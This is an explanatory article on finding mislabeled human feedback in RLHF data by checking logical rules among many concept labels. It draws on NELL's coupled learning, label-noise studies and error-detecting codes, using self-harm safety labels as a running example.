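# Using logical relations among many learned concepts to find mislabeled human feedback

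## What is being checked, and how unreliable are human feedback labels?

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots train them partly on people's judgments of their answers. A person reads an answer, or two answers to the same request, and records a judgment, such as that an answer is a refusal, that it is accurate, or that it is better than the other. Training then makes the system more likely to give the kinds of answers people favored. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The labels, ratings and comparisons used in this training, or by developers to check a finished system, are *oversight data*, and some of them are wrong.

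One way to find wrong labels is to use the logical relations between them. For example, an answer that gives instructions for self-harm is unsafe. If an annotator, the person who labels the answers, has marked an answer both as giving such instructions and as safe, at least one of those labels is wrong, although the contradiction alone doesn't show which. The proposal is to train models of many related concepts together and search their outputs and the human labels for such contradictions. No published study appears to have tested the whole proposal on human feedback, so the evidence has to come from research on its parts.

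### How judgments become training data

The simplest record is a single label, a yes or no about one property of one answer. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety policy at OpenAI into statements that can be labeled this way. For example, "refuses" is true of an answer that contains a statement of inability to comply. A rating puts the answer on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness. A *preference pair* consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. Anthropic's public dataset HH-RLHF, which comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), is made of such pairs. Crowdworkers picked the more helpful and honest answer or, when their task was to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one.

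People cannot read every answer that a system produces during training, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict people's judgments as a score. For preference pairs the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns the scores r_A and r_B of two answers into a probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

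Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the dataset. Suppose the model already scores a good answer 2 points above a bad one, which gives the good answer an 88% probability of being preferred. If the label agrees, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If the annotator clicked on the wrong answer, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores in the wrong direction about seven times as strongly as the correct label would have pushed them in the right one.

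The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this method has grown since OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose reward model used comparisons on 33,000 prompts. By 2026, leading developers run many rounds of training and also reward answers that a program can verify as correct, for example in mathematics. Preference data is still central to safety training, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

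A reward model may also have several outputs, or *reward heads*, on one shared representation. The model represents prompt x and answer y as a list of numbers f(x, y), and head k computes r_k = w_k · f(x, y) with its own weights w_k. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), one head scores overall preference and the others score attributes such as correctness and coherence. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues trained five heads, for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity, and used their average as the reward. These heads learned from scores supplied by two AI models rather than by people, so AI-generated oversight data can also need checking.

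Checking labels with logical rules takes several heads, because a rule needs at least two statements about the same answer and a single score of 3.7 can't contradict anything. Graded scores also have to be converted to yes or no before a rule can apply to them. A *concept classifier*, a learned model of whether one named property holds, gives the yes or no directly, usually with a probability.

### Three kinds of rule

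*Subsumption* means that whenever a narrow label is true of an answer, a broader one is also true of it. *Exclusivity* means that two labels cannot both be true of the same answer. A *type check* restricts a label to items of a stated kind, and neither yes nor no is a proper value for any other item. Entries that break a rule form a *violation*. The running example is a small set of labels for a chatbot's answers to requests about self-harm.

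| Kind of rule | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Subsumption | "Gives self-harm instructions" implies "self-harm content" | Instructions: yes. Self-harm content: no. |
| Subsumption | "Self-harm content" implies "unsafe" | Self-harm content: yes. Unsafe: no. |
| Exclusivity | "Clean refusal" excludes "unsafe" | Clean refusal: yes. Unsafe: yes. |
| Type check | "Judgmental refusal" applies only to a refusal | Any entry for "judgmental refusal" on an answer that complies |

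Combining the rules gives constraints that the table does not list. For example, giving instructions implies being unsafe, and being unsafe rules out a clean refusal, so an answer that gives instructions cannot be a clean refusal. The type check is stricter than subsumption. Since every judgmental refusal is a refusal, subsumption rejects "judgmental refusal: yes" for an answer that complies, but it allows "judgmental refusal: no". The type check rejects both, because the question applies only to refusals, and an annotator who filled it in may have been thinking of a different answer.

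Label sets roughly like this are in use. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide documents a classifier with a category for self-harm, a narrower one for self-harm instructions, and an overall flag for potentially harmful content. In the guide's sample output for a frame from a war movie, "violence" is true and "graphic violence" is false. Those labels are consistent with subsumption, but the reverse would violate it because graphic violence is a kind of violence.

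The guide also warns that the classifier may flag a refusal that discusses harmful content. If "unsafe" meant "touches on a harmful subject", such a refusal would break the exclusivity rule above. In the running example, "unsafe" therefore means that the answer itself supplies or encourages something harmful. "Self-harm content" means that the answer encourages self-harm or tells the reader how to do it, and a "clean refusal" declines without supplying or encouraging anything harmful. The rules hold only under definitions like these, so somebody has to write them down before checking starts.

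### Errors and disagreements

*Label noise* is the difference between the labels annotators recorded and the labels their instructions call for. Annotators give conflicting labels for four main reasons, three of which are errors: slips, misread instructions and systematic bias.

A slip is an accident, such as a misclick or a lapse of attention. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who gave the same answer 47 points on one occasion and 1 point on another, though it only repeated the user's prompt. Software bugs can also cause slips. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-written ratings. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people discovered it only by manual inspection, months after the release.

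Annotators who misread the instructions repeat the same error. Someone who believes that "self-harm content" covers any mention of suicide will give that label to every sympathetic refusal that mentions it. Systematic bias also produces repeated errors, but these come from the annotator's own preferences, especially where the instructions are vague. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some annotators who ranked answers to requests about self-harm favored those with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and the taxonomy in *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly distinguish random from systematic disagreement. The distinction matters because adding annotators per item averages out random errors, but not a bias that most of the annotators share.

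Labels can also differ because annotators really disagree about values or taste, which is not an error. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, call this human label variation and object that major public preference datasets hide it by recording only one label per item. Such disagreement is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two such datasets and found that annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after excluding cases with only slight preferences. They then read samples of these pairs to identify the causes, and a pair could have more than one. Answer length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an ambiguous request played a part in about a fifth of each. In a fifth of the MultiPref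 sample, both answers were refusals and the annotators preferred different ways of refusing.

A correction method that treats the minority vote as wrong would delete all of this disagreement. Logical rules can, in principle, preserve it, because a person who finds an answer harmful and a person who finds it harmless can each give a consistent set of labels.

Sometimes there is no clear line between error and disagreement. Anthropic's researchers let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets this as treating the workers' judgments as evidence rather than asking them to apply the designers' own standard. The researchers later found that they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, but the other 37% is not an error rate because the workers had no set standard to follow. Other labels don't reflect any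 opinion. One annotator in the data of Ghafouri and colleagues rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Random scores like these do the same damage as slips, whether or not they are called errors.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a direct way to separate labeling errors from valid disagreement. Annotators labeled 500 items, each asking whether one sentence follows from another, and explained every label. Later they judged whether their own and their colleagues' explanations made sense. If annotators rejected their own reasons for a label, it counted as an error. Conflicting labels that passed this check counted as valid variation. The process is slow, with the second round alone taking each annotator about 15 hours.

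### How unreliable the labels are

How much annotators agree depends heavily on the question. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), six annotators who sorted 100 answers into "refusal" and "compliance" reached an average kappa of about 0.9. For overall preference, Zhang and colleagues report 0.27 and 0.39 on a weighted version of the measure. The tasks differ, so these numbers are only roughly comparable, but *Safe RLHF* (2023) found a similar pattern within one project. Its crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time on overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when asked about each separately. This higher agreement makes narrow concepts a better basis for rules than broad verdicts, apart from any logical advantages.

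Inconsistent ratings can also skew in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's harm ratings across similar prompts in the PluriHarms dataset. The less consistent half of the annotators rated content an average of 13 points out of 100 less harmful than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. These results are evidence against assuming that careless ratings cancel out, though they don't prove that the consistent annotators were right.

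Annotators might miss bad entries even when shown their own records. Wu tested a similar situation with a design that psychologists use to study "choice blindness". Fifty people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, each chose the better answer in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After ten of the choices, a new page showed the selected answer by itself and asked for reasons. On four of those ten pages, Wu had secretly substituted the rejected answer and labeled it as the participant's choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed.

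The participants' written reasons are more ambiguous than that figure. In 42 cases the reasons fitted the substituted answer, in 69 they fitted the answer the person had really chosen, and in 71 they were too vague to trace to either. Many participants may therefore have remembered their choice and either overlooked the switch or not bothered to mention it. AI models coded most of these replies, and ordinary annotation has no page of this kind. The 91% figure suggests that people will usually miss a wrong entry of their own once it is recorded, not that 91% of labels are wrong. This casts some doubt on methods that rely on annotators to review their own work.

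Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model by swapping the labels of a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. The reward signal is the average margin by which the model scores the preferred answer above the other on unaltered test pairs. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved this margin for a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 32.6% halved it for one with 2 billion. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, changed little, dropping by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

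The Bradley–Terry formula explains much of the gap. If 16% of labels flip at random, a true preference of 88% appears in the data as 0.84 × 88% + 0.16 × 12%, or about 76%. The best-fitting margin shrinks from 2 to 1.15, but the better answer still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Corruption also changes some rankings, which matters more than a smaller margin. At 10% corruption, the model ordered 11% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels, and at 30% corruption it ordered 20% differently. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins instead of a random 30%, the share rose to 40% in the smaller model. Errors on close calls, which are presumably the most common kind, therefore do the most harm, and the usual accuracy test barely detects random errors at moderate rates.

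Published noise estimates exist for public datasets, but they need careful interpretation. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five of these datasets. Cleanlab is a program that flags labels to which a trained classifier assigns a low probability.

| Dataset | Labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm, 0 to 3, from people and AI models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
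| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, 0 to 4, from people | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score, 1 to 10, from an AI model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Choice between two AI answers, from people | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Preference between two Reddit comments, from people | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The last column is the share that software flagged, with no human confirmation. For the three rated datasets, Pan and colleagues split each scale into high and low at its median, which is easier to judge than a preference. The two high figures come from preference data. The 321,600 samples of HH-RLHF are exactly two for each training pair, so the classifier seems to have judged each answer separately. A rejected answer is often decent but was paired with a better one, and a classifier can't detect this from one answer alone. SHP, which *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*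 (2024) describes as Reddit questions with their top comments from 18 fields, is an extreme case of this problem, since most of its answers are presumably good. Wu puts the existing noise in HH-RLHF at 10–15%. The table is better evidence of how hard it is to estimate noise in preference data than of how much noise there is.

### The proposal

In the first of the proposal's three steps, developers train classifiers or reward heads for many related concepts, because annotators rarely record more than a few labels per answer and the rules need several. Suppose an answer opens with an apology and then describes a method of self-harm, and the annotator has entered only "clean refusal: yes". The record contains no other label that could contradict this one. If a classifier for "gives self-harm instructions" assigns the answer a probability of 97%, that prediction conflicts with the annotator's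 label.

A program then checks each answer's human labels and predictions against the written rules. In this example, the instructions imply "unsafe" and "unsafe" excludes "clean refusal", so the program reports a violation. The method is most promising for finding mistakes that affect one label but leave related labels correct. A bias that shifts all the related labels together may break no rule. A preference between two answers, with no other labels, gives these rules little to check, although a set of preferences can still form a cycle.

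Violations go to a reviewer, who sees the answer, the conflicting entries and the rule that connects them. In this case the reviewer would probably correct the annotator's label. In other cases the classifier will be wrong, for example because it mistook a hotline referral for instructions, or the rule will need rewording because it flags a refusal that only names the danger.

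## Where did the idea come from, and did it work there?

The idea comes from machine reading, the branch of AI that extracts facts from text. In 2009 Andrew Carlson, Tom Mitchell and others at Carnegie Mellon University wanted a program to read hundreds of millions of web pages and fill in lists of things such as cities, athletes and companies, along with relations such as which athlete plays for which team. Ordinary training would have required many hand-labeled examples for every list. The group instead supplied about a dozen for each and had the program label the rest, using logical rules between the lists to catch its mistakes. This work grew into the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which began running continuously in January 2010.

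### Semantic drift

Researchers call this way of learning from a few examples bootstrapping. The program starts with known members of a category, called seeds, and searches the text for phrases that often surround them. From Paris and Pittsburgh it might learn the pattern "mayor of X". It then collects other words that appear in place of X, adds them to the list of cities, and uses the longer list to find more patterns.

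Each round therefore learns from the output of the round before, including its mistakes. In the talk *Never Ending Language Learning*, Mitchell gives the example of the pattern "live in X", which fits cities but also fits "denial". Once "denial" is on the list of cities, the program learns the pattern "traits such as X", which adds "anxiety" and "selfishness". Errors accumulate in this way until the learned concept is no longer the intended one, a problem called *semantic drift*. The program's own results don't reveal the errors, because the entries and patterns fit each other. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2009) call such results "internally consistent, but nevertheless incorrect" in *Coupling Semi-Supervised Learning of Categories and Relations*.

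*Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlson, 2010) shows drift in real data. With 15 countries as seeds, the five best patterns were "war with X", "ambassador to X", "war in X", "occupation of X" and "invasion of X". These patterns wrongly added "planet Earth", "North Africa" and Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, to the list of countries. Carlson then removed patterns that occurred very often with known members of categories that exclude "country". The new top five were phrases like "nations such as X" and "countries other than X", which are much harder to misapply. The lists for the other categories supplied the non-countries, so nobody had to label them.

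### Three kinds of coupling

Carlson's word for a constraint between learned classifiers is *coupling*, and it comes in three kinds. Output constraints link different labels of the same item, and they include subsumption and exclusivity:

athlete(x) → person(x)

athlete(x) → not sport(x)

In the 2009 system, these rules passed examples from one category to another. Every new athlete became a positive example for "person". When "Boston" joined the list of cities, it became a negative example for "scientist", and so did the pattern "mayor of X".

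Compositional constraints link the label of a pair to the labels of its members. NELL's type checks are of this kind:

playsFor(x, y) → athlete(x) and team(y)

The rule that only a refusal can be a "judgmental refusal" is similar, since one label determines whether another can apply.

Multi-view agreement links two classifiers that judge the same category from different evidence. One might use only the sentences that mention "Pittsburgh", and the other only the web lists that contain it. If both are reasonably accurate, they should usually agree on whether Pittsburgh is a city.

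### How the Coupled Pattern Learner works

Carlson's main test of the rules used a program called the Coupled Pattern Learner. It received 44 categories and 27 relations, mostly about companies and sports, with 15 seeds for each. Categories also had five starting patterns. Most categories excluded one another, with exceptions such as "sports team" and "university", since one name can refer to both. The text was 514 million sentences from 200 million web pages. In every round, the program went through four steps for each category and relation:

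1. It extracted candidates by finding phrases that filled the gaps in recently accepted patterns, and kept the 1,000 that occurred with the most patterns. It found candidate patterns in the same way, from recently accepted entries.
2. It filtered out candidates that conflicted with the exclusivity rules.
3. It ranked the remaining entries by how many accepted patterns they occurred with. It ranked patterns by the share of their occurrences that involved accepted entries, so a pattern that appeared 1,000 times, 400 of them with known cities, scored 0.4.
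4. It promoted, or permanently accepted, up to 100 entries and five patterns. An entry had to occur with at least two accepted patterns, and a pattern with at least two accepted entries. The type checks applied here: both members of a pair had to be candidates for the right categories and not already accepted in a category that excluded them.

The filter in the second step was a soft constraint. A candidate survived if

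supporting occurrences ≥ 3 × conflicting occurrences

where supporting occurrences are those with the category's own patterns, and conflicting occurrences are those with patterns of categories that exclude it. For example, a name that appears 60 times in patterns for cities can appear up to 20 times in patterns for companies and still count as a candidate city. A hard rule would have rejected it after one conflict. That would be too strict for web text, which contains plenty of noise and ambiguous words such as "China", a country but also a material for dishes. Carlson never tuned the factor of 3, and later raised it to 10 without a formal comparison, so the experiments don't show how strict such a filter should be.

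### What the rules gained

To measure the effect of the rules, Carlson ran the program for ten rounds with them and ten without. Crowd workers then judged 30 randomly chosen entries for each category and relation, with three workers per entry and the majority deciding. Carlson checked 100 of these verdicts and agreed with 96. The table gives averages per category or relation. Precision is the share of promoted entries that were correct, and the "matched" column compares the two versions after the same number of promotions.

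| | Precision with rules | Precision without rules | Without rules, matched | Promoted with rules | Promoted without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 78% | 41% | 62% | 360 | 960 |
| Relations | 89% | 69% | 79% | 95 | 463 |

The 37-point gap for categories overstates how much the rules improved each decision. A program that accepts fewer entries can accept only the easy ones, and it has less time to drift. The matched column removes this advantage and leaves a gain of 16 points for categories and 10 for relations. Both comparisons were statistically significant.

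The rules also reduced the number of correct entries. When each category is weighted by its size, precision was 79% with the rules and 42% without them. That works out to about 284 correct and 76 wrong entries per category with the rules, compared with 403 correct and 557 wrong without them. The loss was much greater for relations, with roughly 86 correct entries instead of 282. In label checking, a similar loss would mean that the rules flag some correct labels as suspicious, and reviewers spend time checking each one.

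The 2009 experiment gives a better idea of which rules mattered. Carlson and colleagues ran an earlier version of the system on 16 categories and 14 relations for 15 rounds, and removed one group of rules at a time. A judge who didn't know which version had produced an entry decided whether it was correct.

| Average precision | All rules | Limited exclusivity and subsumption | No type checks |
|---|---|---|---|
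| Categories | 83% | 63% | 79% |
| Relations | 84% | 66% | 42% |
| All | 84% | 64% | 62% |

The limited version still shared the original seeds between categories, but not the entries it learned later. Type checks made little difference to the categories but a large difference to the relations. For "athlete plays for team", precision was 100% with all the rules and 0% without type checks. The full system's lead over the version with limited sharing grew from six points after five rounds to 20 points after 15, so part of the value of the rules was that they stopped early mistakes from becoming training data.

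Even with all the rules, some categories drifted. "Country" had 1,637 entries, including "Bayfield Peninsula" and "Baltic Republics", which is several times the number of actual countries. "Hobby" turned into a general list of plural nouns after the system learned the pattern "the types of X".

### A weaker result with web lists

Carlson also added the rules to SEAL, an existing program that reads lists and tables on web pages. SEAL searches for pages that contain several seeds, finds the formatting code that surrounds all of them, and extracts whatever else appears in the same formatting. In one example, a page about members of Congress yields all 50 US states, but also Guam and Puerto Rico, which are territories. If the system already has Guam in a category that excludes "state", it discards the page as too general, because a single excluded entry is enough to reject a page.

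For categories, the rules raised average precision from 59% to 78%, while promotions fell from 976 to 271 per category. For relations, precision was 91% with or without the rules. When both versions made the same number of promotions, the one with rules did better on 22 categories and relations and worse on 18. That split could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), so most of the measurable benefit came from making fewer promotions.

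Carlson's explanation for the relations is that SEAL already had strict matching requirements for them. It searched for pairs of names, and its templates had to match the text between the two names as well as the text on either side. A page that met these requirements was usually a real list of the relation, so the rules had few mistakes to remove. The rules could likewise add little to a safety classifier that is already accurate.

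Requiring two learners to agree helped more. Carlson combined the pattern learner and the list learner and promoted only the entries that both proposed. Precision rose to 90% for categories and 95% for relations, and the gain over either learner alone remained significant when equal numbers of entries were compared. The combination promoted 207 entries as countries with an estimated precision of 93%, while the pattern learner alone had promoted 1,000 at 57%. The two learners tend to make different mistakes. The pattern learner might classify "pollution" as a city because of the phrase "problems that affect cities, such as pollution", but "pollution" is unlikely to appear in a web list of cities. The combination again promoted fewer entries, especially for relations, where often only one of the two learners found much.

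### How a poor classifier spoiled a type check

The pattern learner's precision on the relation "sport uses sports equipment" was 33%, up from 3% without rules, but the average for relations was 89%. The type check for this relation accepts a pair only if the second member is a candidate for "sports equipment", and only 20% of the entries that the pattern learner promoted to that category were correct. As a result, wrong pairs such as "soccer" and "player" passed the check.

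The same relation also hurt the combined learner. When each learner was judged on five pairs, the combined learner got one right, while the list learner on its own got all five. Five pairs are too few to prove much, but they pulled the combined learner's average for relations down to 91%, below the list learner's 97%. Carlson attributes the poor result to the bad type check.

A type check on human feedback would have the same weakness. If the classifier for "refusal" mistakes cautious but complete answers for refusals, the check would accept incorrect "judgmental refusal" labels on them. If the classifier misses very short refusals, the check would flag correct labels on those. The rule is sound in both cases, so to find the problem, reviewers would have to measure the accuracy of each classifier the rule relies on.

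### NELL's later years

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes NELL's first 67 days. The system now had 123 categories and 55 relations. It combined the pattern and list learners with a classifier based on the words and letters in a name and a program that inferred new relations from known ones. It accepted 242,453 facts with an estimated precision of 74%, but precision fell from 90% in the first third of the rounds to 71% in the second and 57% in the last. One reason is that the easy facts came first. Another is that NELL never removed accepted facts, so its errors stayed in the training data.

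Agreement between components didn't always help, because they sometimes made the same mistake. The pattern learner started from "cookies", a correct entry under baked goods, and learned the phrase "X are enabled in", which is about web browsers. That phrase led it to "persistent cookies", a kind of browser file. The classifier that looked at names gave a high probability to anything ending in "cookies", so the system accepted "persistent cookies" as a baked good.

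After 100 rounds, a collaborator reviewed the 320,892 category entries that NELL had promoted. Carlson reports that the collaborator marked 5,762 as individual errors and discarded another 76,146 because NELL had promoted them after their whole category had drifted. Some of the discarded entries may have been correct, but drift was a much bigger problem than scattered mistakes. Categories often drifted because NELL had no similar category whose members it could rule out. For example, "ethnic group" filled up with languages because NELL had no category for languages.

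This suggests that the most useful exclusivity rules are those between a concept and what people or programs confuse it with. For "self-harm content", that would include sympathetic answers that discuss suicide without encouraging it. If the label set has no label for such answers, an annotator can mark them all as self-harm content without contradicting any other label.

*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that NELL did improve in later years. By July 2017, NELL held about 117 million candidate facts, though only 3% of them with high confidence. It had more than 4,000 learning tasks and over a million constraints, many of which it had derived from its own facts. The constraints were mostly soft, and the system could now delete facts. To track accuracy, the researchers ran versions of NELL from 12 points between 2010 and 2016 on web text and judged about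 11,000 of the resulting facts by hand. Accuracy on the most confident predictions rose over the period.

That wasn't due to the rules alone. NELL also gained new components and more text, and people sent it 85,088 corrections in its first 802 rounds, nearly all of them pointing out false facts. Precision also varied widely between categories. It was above 95% for rivers and body parts, but well below 50% for "machine learning author", which wrongly included computer scientists from other fields. The public record of the project becomes sparse in 2019. In February and March of that year, users reported in the *NELL* forum on Google Groups that NELL's server seemed to be down.

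Some of NELL's errors went uncorrected. For example, it learned to treat phrases ending in "layer" as positions in a sports team, so it listed "cloud layer" alongside "quarterback". No rule contradicted this, and NELL had no easy way to discover the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues regard this as a general limit on learners, which can measure whether their outputs are consistent but not whether they are correct. They leave open the question of when consistency implies correctness, although they did find conditions under which agreement between classifiers can be used to determine their error rates.

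### From machine labels to human labels

In NELL, the rules filtered labels that a machine had proposed from a few trusted seeds. The program dropped any candidate that conflicted with accepted entries. This was a reasonable default, because the seeds were almost certainly right and the web offered plenty of other candidates. With human feedback, the labels in doubt are the human ones, and the classifiers that would check them have usually learned from those same labels. When labels conflict, it is no longer obvious which one is wrong, and dropping the human label throws away a judgment that somebody paid for, possibly on a rare and important kind of answer.

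The soft filter also relied on repetition. "Chicago" appears in thousands of sentences, so the program could weigh supporting occurrences against conflicting ones. A chatbot's answer usually has one label per question, or a few if several annotators read it, so probabilities from concept classifiers would have to replace the counts. They are useful only if they are reasonably accurate.

The way the rules work does carry over. They turned labels for one concept into evidence about another, and they helped most when the underlying learner accepted entries too readily and the rules covered its typical confusions. But the comparisons measured how many of the accepted entries were correct, while a developer checking human feedback would need to know how many of the rejected ones were wrong.

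Some of the human labels in Carlson's experiments were also doubtful. Crowd workers judged the program's output, and Carlson found four mistakes in a sample of 100 of their verdicts. In one, most of the workers had said that love seats are not furniture. A subsumption rule that every seat is furniture could have exposed this mistake, but Carlson applied the rules only to the program's labels.

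## How many wrong labels can a set of logical rules expose?

For a small set of yes-or-no labels, we can count the errors that the rules expose. The rules work like an error-detecting code, which lets the receiver of a message sent over a noisy line notice altered digits without knowing the original. Sender and receiver agree that only certain strings of 0s and 1s are valid, so any other string must contain an error. For labels, the valid strings are the combinations that the rules allow, and a wrong label is visible only if it turns a valid combination into an invalid one.

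Statistical offices have checked survey forms like this for decades. In a 1976 article, reprinted in the United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994), Fellegi and Holt showed how to rewrite complicated rules as lists of forbidden combinations, such as an age under 15 with a marital status other than single. Database researchers call rules in this form denial constraints. *HoloClean* (2017), which describes a program for repairing databases, gives the example that no two records may have the same zip code but different cities.

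The self-harm example has three forbidden combinations: instructions without self-harm content, self-harm content without "unsafe", and "unsafe" together with "clean refusal".

### Counting the visible errors

A four-digit record can represent the labels "instructions", "self-harm content", "unsafe" and "clean refusal", in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Five of the 16 possible records are valid.

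| Valid record | Kind of answer | Single errors that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0001 | Clean refusal | 3 of 4 |
| 0000 | Harmless answer that doesn't refuse | 2 of 4 |
| 0010 | Unsafe, but not about self-harm | 2 of 4 |
| 0110 | Encourages self-harm without instructions | 2 of 4 |
| 1110 | Gives self-harm instructions | 3 of 4 |

The *Hamming distance* between two records is the number of labels on which they differ. A single wrong label produces a record at distance 1 from the correct one, and the rules miss the error if the new record is also valid. In the table, each record is at distance 1 from the records directly above and below it. Each of these four neighboring pairs allows two undetected errors, one in each direction, so the rules detect the other 12 of the 20 possible single errors, or 60%.

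Some of the errors the rules miss are serious. If an annotator overlooks the instructions in an answer that gives them, 1110 becomes 0110, which is valid. If the annotator overlooks the harm in an unsafe answer on another subject, 0010 becomes 0000, which is also valid. The rules catch the error when an annotator marks the instructions and the self-harm content but forgets to mark the answer as unsafe.

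The 60% figure assumes that each record has at most one error, that all four labels are equally likely to be wrong, and that the five kinds of answer are equally common. In practice most answers are probably harmless, and for those the rules catch only half of single errors. If the first two assumptions hold, the detection rate stays between 50% and 75% for any mix of answers.

Adding a label can raise the number of errors the rules expose. Suppose annotators also mark whether each answer is "safe", defined as the opposite of "unsafe". The rules then catch 14 of the 20 errors in the original labels, plus every error in the new one. But this helps only with careless mistakes, because an annotator who has misjudged an answer will probably give it wrong labels that are consistent with each other.

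### Why meaningful labels make a weak code

In coding theory, if the smallest Hamming distance between any two valid strings is d, the code detects any combination of up to d − 1 errors and can correct up to (d − 1)/2, rounded down. In the self-harm example d is 1, so the rules aren't guaranteed to detect even a single wrong label, although they catch many.

In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Dietterich and Bakiri built stronger codes for classifiers. One of them uses 15 yes-or-no classifiers to recognize the ten handwritten digits, and the correct answers for any two digits differ on at least seven classifiers. A program compares the 15 outputs with the correct answers for each digit and picks the closest match, which is the right digit even if three classifiers are wrong. The drawback is that the classifiers have to answer arbitrary questions, such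 as whether the image shows a 0, 4, 5, 8 or 9.

They also looked at codes made of meaningful questions, such as whether the digit contains a vertical line. These codes tend to have very small distances because designers often add a question just to separate two classes, which then differ only on that question. Labels for human feedback have the same weakness. For example, the label "instructions" separates answers that explain how to self-harm from answers that only encourage it. Nothing else in the record distinguishes them, so no rule can check that label when the other three are correct.

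A larger set of meaningful labels can do better. In *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues described 60 words by people's answers to 218 questions, such as "can you hold it?". They trained a program to predict these answers from brain scans of people thinking about the words. Given a scan for one of two words that were missing from the training data, the program picked the right word 80.9% of the time on average, although many of its individual predictions were presumably wrong. Their analysis also shows that the program can identify a class despite several wrong predictions only if that class differs from all the others in many properties.

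### Finding the wrong label

Detecting an error is easier than locating it. For example, the record 1100 is marked as having instructions and self-harm content but not as unsafe. Only one valid record, 1110, differs from it by one label, so the most likely explanation is that the annotator forgot to mark "unsafe". But two valid records differ from 1010 by one label, and the rules don't show which is correct. Either the annotator missed the self-harm content and the record should be 1110, or the annotator marked "instructions" by mistake and it should be 0010.

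Choosing the nearest valid record is also the usual method in official statistics. Fellegi and Holt proposed changing as few entries as possible because this keeps most of the original data and, if errors are rare, probably finds the wrong entries. In the self-harm example, this method identifies the wrong label for six of the 12 visible single errors. The other six each produce a record with two equally close repairs.

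The method can also choose the wrong repair without any sign of an error. In the earlier example, an answer opens with an apology and then describes a method of self-harm. An annotator who stops reading after the apology records a clean refusal, 0001. If a classifier then corrects only the first label, the record becomes 1001. The nearest valid record is 0001, so the fewest-changes method would discard the classifier's prediction, the only correct label of the four. The true record, 1110, is three changes away because the annotator's one misjudgment also made the other three labels wrong.

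Statistics Netherlands had a similar problem with business surveys. According to *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization*, human editors there sometimes swapped the values of a cost and its matching revenue, presumably because the business had entered each in the other's field. The fewest-changes method counts a swap as two changes, so any repair that needs only one change ranks ahead of it. The article proposes counting operations instead of changed entries, so that a swap can count as one. Similarly, a developer could treat "misled by an apology" as a single operation that changes three labels. The record 1001 would then have two equally simple repairs, and a program could send it to a reviewer instead of deleting the correct prediction. But someone has to think of each operation in advance.

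Statistical estimates of how reliable each label is can also help find the wrong one. If a person has to check, the rules can reduce the work. When a reviewer confirms that an answer gives self-harm instructions, the other three labels follow, but if it doesn't give them, all three remain undetermined. Platanios, Kapoor and Horvitz (2017), in *Active Learning amidst Logical Knowledge*, studied this for labels that exclude one another and proved that the most informative label to check is the one most likely to be true, because confirming it rules out all the others. The usual advice is to check the most uncertain label, which can be a different one when there are many items to choose from.

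### "At most one" and "exactly one"

Suppose four labels describe how a chatbot responded: "full answer", "partial answer", "refusal" and "clarifying question". If at most one can be true, there are five valid records, one for each label and one in which all four are false. This rule catches 12 of the 20 possible single-label errors. It misses every error on items where all four labels should be "no", and every case in which an annotator fails to mark the true label.

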